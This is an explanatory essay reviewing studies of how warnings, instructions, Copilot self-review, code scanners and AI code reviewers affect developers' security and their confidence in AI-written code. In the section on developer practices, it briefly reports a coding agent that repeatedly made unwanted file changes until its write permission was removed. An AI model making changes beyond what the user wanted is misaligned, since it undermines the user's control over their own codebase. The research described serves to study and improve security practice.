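Telling developers that a suggestion is insecure is the most direct way to correct their trust in it. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) studied 76 freelance developers who had to write code that stores passwords. Three of the four groups used an imitation of ChatGPT that the researchers had set up to suggest the weak algorithm MD5. The researchers tested prompts to think about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password guidelines from OWASP and the American standards agency NIST.

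The prompts and guidelines made developers more aware of security. They also reduced the use of insecure code, according to the summary of the experiment in *From Preventive to Reactive*. Yet 32% of the developers who were notified of the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak method. They believed it was secure, and many were confident.

The 32% does not by itself measure how well a warning works, because that depends on how many developers would have accepted the suggestion without one. For example, 80 of 100 developers might accept it unwarned, 20 of them with doubts. If a warning leads those 20 and another 28 to refuse, the remaining 32 still accept it confidently. The number who trust insecure code then falls from 60 to 32, but the recognition rate also falls, from 25% to zero, because only the developers who are hardest to convince still accept the code.

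The assistant in this experiment was deliberately made bad, so the warnings about it were correct. Real tools also raise false alarms, and developers who have dismissed several may dismiss a true warning too.

### Asking for secure code, before or after the task

In 2024, an overlapping team tested a simpler measure, reported in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026). The team hired 80 freelancers to write a registration feature in Java and randomly assigned them to four groups of 20. One group was told "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", one was told to use an AI tool of their choice, one was given both instructions and one was given neither. Everyone was free to use AI, so the experiment had no control group without it.

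The researchers scored password storage from 0 to 7, with 6 as the industry standard. Solutions earned points for features such as a salt, a random value added to each password so that two people with the same password get different scrambled results. If a first solution left the passwords readable, the researchers asked whoever wrote it to store them securely and submit again.

| Instructions | Left passwords readable at first | Average first score | Average final score |
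|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The groups that received the security instruction had significantly higher first scores than the other groups. A later request also helped. Of the 41 people who had left passwords readable, 35 submitted a new solution, and 19 of those reached the industry standard.

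The other six declined because they thought their passwords were already safe. All six had used Base64, which rewrites data with a limited set of characters and which anyone can reverse without a key. It turns "secret" into "c2VjcmV0", which looks scrambled, and three were confident that the password was "encrypted". Asking them to store passwords securely could not correct this mistake, because they believed they already had, but telling them that Base64 was the problem might have.

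Yardim and colleagues also report that, among people who received both instructions, those who used AI scored higher. This is weak evidence that AI made the code safer, because the people who did not use it may have paid little attention to either instruction. Seven people did not use AI although the researchers had told them to, and six of them also left passwords readable at first.

Instructions also cannot remove practical obstacles. In the team's smaller lab study with 21 students, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a deliberately slow scrambling method suited to passwords. One student could not get the bcrypt library to work and asked how to scramble a password without adding libraries. ChatGPT then offered SHA-256 without the salt. SHA-256 is fast, which lets attackers guess passwords quickly. The student used that version, which scored 2 out of 7.

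A safe default protects even developers who never think about the flaw. On the Adelaide connection task, 41 of the 44 developers kept the certificate check that Java makes by default, but none added the hostname check, which developers have to turn on themselves. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that designers should make security libraries easier to use safely. A default hostname check would have made the developers' code safer and their confidence more accurate.

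### Asking Copilot to review finished code

Developers can also ask an assistant to look for flaws once the code works. After their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues added one message to each of the 38 Copilot chats that were still available: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices".

| Mistake | Copilot's response |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified encryption standard | Fixed 13 of 14, gave advice on the other |
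| Accepted every certificate | Fixed the only case |
| No hostname check | Fixed 42%, gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest |
| Application secret stored unprotected | Advised against it, did not fix it |
| Access token stored unencrypted | Suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which are inadequate |
| No state parameter, no PKCE, no authentication of Google | Did not fix or mention them |

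The hostname percentages are consistent with repairs in 8 of 19 programs and advice in 5 of the other 11. PKCE, in the last row, checks that the program exchanging a login code is the one that requested it.

A partly successful review could give false reassurance. Suppose Copilot reviews a program that uses an outdated encryption standard and does not check the hostname. If Copilot replaces the standard and explains why, but leaves out the hostname check, the developer sees a real improvement while an attacker can still impersonate the server. The developer might have doubted the code when nobody had checked it for security, but the review removes that reason for doubt.

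No experiment seems to have measured whether this happens. Mousavi and colleagues ran the extra prompt themselves, so the developers never saw the revised code or rated its security.

A review can add only limited false confidence, because few developers doubt their code beforehand. Let r be the share of insecure programs whose developers recognise the problem before the review, and f the share that the review makes secure. In the worst case, the review removes all doubt about the programs that remain insecure. The share of the initially insecure programs that are both insecure and trusted then changes from 1 − r to 1 − f, so it rises only if f is smaller than r.

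Among the Adelaide developers using Copilot, r was 7%, or 30% if neutral answers count as doubt. On the connection task, f could be as high as 42% if the programs that gained a hostname check had no other flaws. At 42%, the review would do more good than harm even if it made every developer confident. On the login task, f was zero because every program still lacked a state parameter, so removing any developer's doubt would do only harm.

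This calculation covers only the author. A colleague who hears that Copilot has already reviewed the code may also read it less carefully.

### Practices that developers invented

The developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed had developed their own ways of controlling AI tools, without formal guidance from their employers. One gave the AI a prompt template before each job that described the application's structure, interfaces and testing tools. Another began the coding session by writing a configuration file for the agent, with rules for code style and error handling. Bappy and colleagues describe such templates as security-oriented, but the contents they report mostly concern consistency.

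A template could include security rules just as easily. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, published a guide to writing standing instructions for Copilot, Claude, Cursor and other assistants. These instructions apply to every request, so they suit developers who leave security out of their prompts. OpenSSF recommends keeping them specific. For example, a rule to check that the certificate matches the hostname would give an assistant clearer guidance than the word "securely" did in the Adelaide experiment.

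Other developers limited what the agent could do. One removed its permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Another preferred to review each proposed change separately, and was alarmed to realise during the session that the agent could run scripts on their computer. Restricting permissions limits the damage an agent can do while it works, but does not make its proposed code more secure. Reviewing small changes might make the code more secure if the developer knows which flaws to look for.

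Bappy and colleagues did not compare developers who used these strategies with developers who did not, so their evidence does not fully support their claim that the strategies are effective. Asking the agent whether any concerns remained was the only strategy they saw uncover a security problem.

Some developers tried to adjust how much they trusted the AI. One treated it "as my colleague who is slightly a junior engineer", trusting it but not completely. Such developers were more likely to describe careful review habits, but they did not consistently bring up security when they programmed. Yardim and colleagues found a similar gap in their lab study, where 14 of 21 students said they distrusted AI's security suggestions, but only two checked every piece of AI code before using it. A developer's general scepticism therefore does not reliably show whether they checked a particular function.

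An assistant might encourage more specific doubts by showing alternatives. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people who saw several AI answers, some of them inconsistent, relied on the AI less and understood the material better. A developer who saw two versions of a login function, one with a state parameter and one without, would have a reason to ask what the parameter was for.

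### What code scanners miss

A code scanner works whether or not the developer has doubts, but it can only find flaws that its rules cover. Before grading the Waterloo solutions by hand, Asare and colleagues tried CodeQL on some test samples, and it detected none of the vulnerabilities. It did find the flaws in examples from its own collection, so a faulty installation does not explain the misses.

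Their paper gives no reason for the failure. CodeQL often traces data from where a user enters it to where it can do harm. The Waterloo problems used placeholder functions for parts of the program, which may have kept CodeQL from following the data all the way.

In preliminary tests, Mousavi and colleagues similarly found that CryptoGuard, a scanner with a reputation for precision, missed the relevant mistakes in encrypted connections. They found no automated tool for detecting the login mistakes.

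Both teams were only deciding how to grade their participants' code, so these trials do not give a general detection rate. Scanners can work well on flaws they have good rules for, and Pearce and colleagues relied on CodeQL to find many of the vulnerabilities in their 2021 test of Copilot. Developers also have to act on the results. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Johnson and colleagues, who found that developers misread scanners' warnings or lacked the context to judge their severity.

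A report without warnings means only that no rule matched the code. All the vulnerable Waterloo samples would have produced a report without warnings. A developer who takes such a report as proof of security becomes more confident without having safer code.

### AI reviewers that block code for the wrong reason

An AI reviewer reads a proposed code change and comments on it, much as a colleague would. Such tools are more attractive as the volume of code grows. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly changes recorded there rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026.

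In an independent test in early 2025, Amro and Alalfi gave the preview version of Copilot's code review seven collections of vulnerable programs, which together contained hundreds of known flaws. The tool made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. It reviewed 878 files of one large C program without commenting on any.

The results also varied between attempts. For one web project, Copilot made no comments the first time and seven the second, some about password fields and input handling. For a mobile app, it skipped the file that lists the app's permissions, although Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in that file when the researchers asked. A developer who received no comments therefore had little reason to feel safer.

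Some of these submissions contained around a thousand files, far more than a colleague would normally review at once, and their size may have made Copilot perform worse. The test is also nearly two years old.

Newer automated code reviewers can block many vulnerable changes, but sometimes for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with PRGuard, a tool they built. On 12 vulnerable changes from real projects, each tool blocked 10. PRGuard identified the flaw and gave evidence for it in all 10 of its blocks, while CodeRabbit did so in 4.

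The researchers had used PRGuard to find these 12 flaws, so its score is not a fair estimate of how well it works. CodeRabbit's results still show that a tool can block changes based on wrong or unsupported diagnoses, which a count of blocked changes does not reveal.

In one case, a program accepted an identifier from a user without checking that it belonged to the current project, so people could reach other projects' data. A reviewer blocked the change but reported a different problem with how the web page displayed a secret. A developer who fixed that problem might reasonably think they had dealt with the objection, even though the program still wouldn't check the identifier.

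Missing checks were a particular weakness. Across 14 changes with this kind of flaw, CodeRabbit and PRGuard each blocked 9, but PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, identified three times as many of the actual flaws as CodeRabbit. Across a larger set of 31 vulnerable changes, it identified 1.38 times as many. The researchers had an interest in their own tool doing well, but they hid the tools' names from the graders. The graders were language models, and people settled their disagreements.

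Chen and colleagues also included 50 safe changes, each a complete repair of a vulnerable one, to count false alarms, since a reviewer could catch every vulnerable change by blocking everything. Even a modest false-alarm rate matters because most changes in an ordinary project may be safe. If 50 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, a reviewer that blocks 80% of vulnerable changes and 10% of safe ones will block 40 vulnerable changes and 95 safe ones. About 70% of its objections would be wrong, and developers might start overriding the correct ones too.

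### Why a reviewer may miss the writer's mistakes

In the Adelaide follow-up, Copilot reviewed code that developers had written with Copilot. Such a review can catch mistakes the model made because it did not apply a rule it had learned. It is less likely to catch a flaw if the model rarely connects the relevant rule with the task, because asking again does not add the missing knowledge.

The results fit this explanation. When asked to review the code, Copilot fixed nearly all the outdated encryption standards but never mentioned the state parameter. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that Copilot did worse on the login task because such logins are complex and public code contains many insecure examples. Another company's model may have been trained on much of the same code, so using a different model for the review would not necessarily help.

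Copilot also did the review in the same conversation as the original work, so its context included the earlier requests and answers. Even a reviewer without that history can repeat a mistaken assumption. Chen and colleagues warn that a change's comments, documentation and tests may all be based on the assumption that a security condition holds, and that a reviewer has to check this against the code. An agent may write all three itself, and if it wrongly assumes that a profile request always contains the user's own number, its tests may be based on the same assumption and pass.

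The Adelaide results do not prove that using the same model to write and review code caused the missed flaws. Developers who worked without Copilot also left out the state parameter, and no other model reviewed the same code. A better test would have two models each write a set of programs and then review both sets. If each model missed more of its own flaws than the other model did, that would be good evidence that models tend to miss the kinds of flaws they introduce.

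### Measuring whether confidence became more accurate

Most of these studies measured what developers wrote or what a tool detected. To find out whether a warning or an automated review makes confidence more accurate, researchers would need to ask developers, before and after it, how secure they think their code is, and have examiners grade both versions. A comparison group should answer the same questions twice without the warning or review, since being asked again may be enough to make developers doubt their code.

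Developers should estimate the chance that their code is secure against a particular attack, separately from whether it works. Researchers can then measure the accuracy of these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 if the code is secure, 0 if it is not). A lower score is better. A developer who estimates 80% for each of five programs scores 0.16 if four are secure and 0.52 if only one is.

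A confident developer's score can improve only because the code got safer, as it did with HILDE. To test judgment separately, researchers could ask all developers to rate the security of the same programs, some secure and some not. Developers who had only become more doubtful would lower their ratings of both kinds, while those whose judgment had improved would mainly lower their ratings of the insecure ones. Asking them to name the flaw would show whether they doubted the code for the right reason.

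Future studies should use tasks easy enough that some people write secure code, which nobody did in the Adelaide experiment. Researchers should also record whether each developer would approve the code, ask for a review or hold it back, because a developer who gives a neutral rating could do any of these. Asking developers again a few weeks later would show whether any new doubts last once the code has been running without trouble.

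The groups would also have to be larger than in most experiments so far, especially if a short warning has only a small effect.
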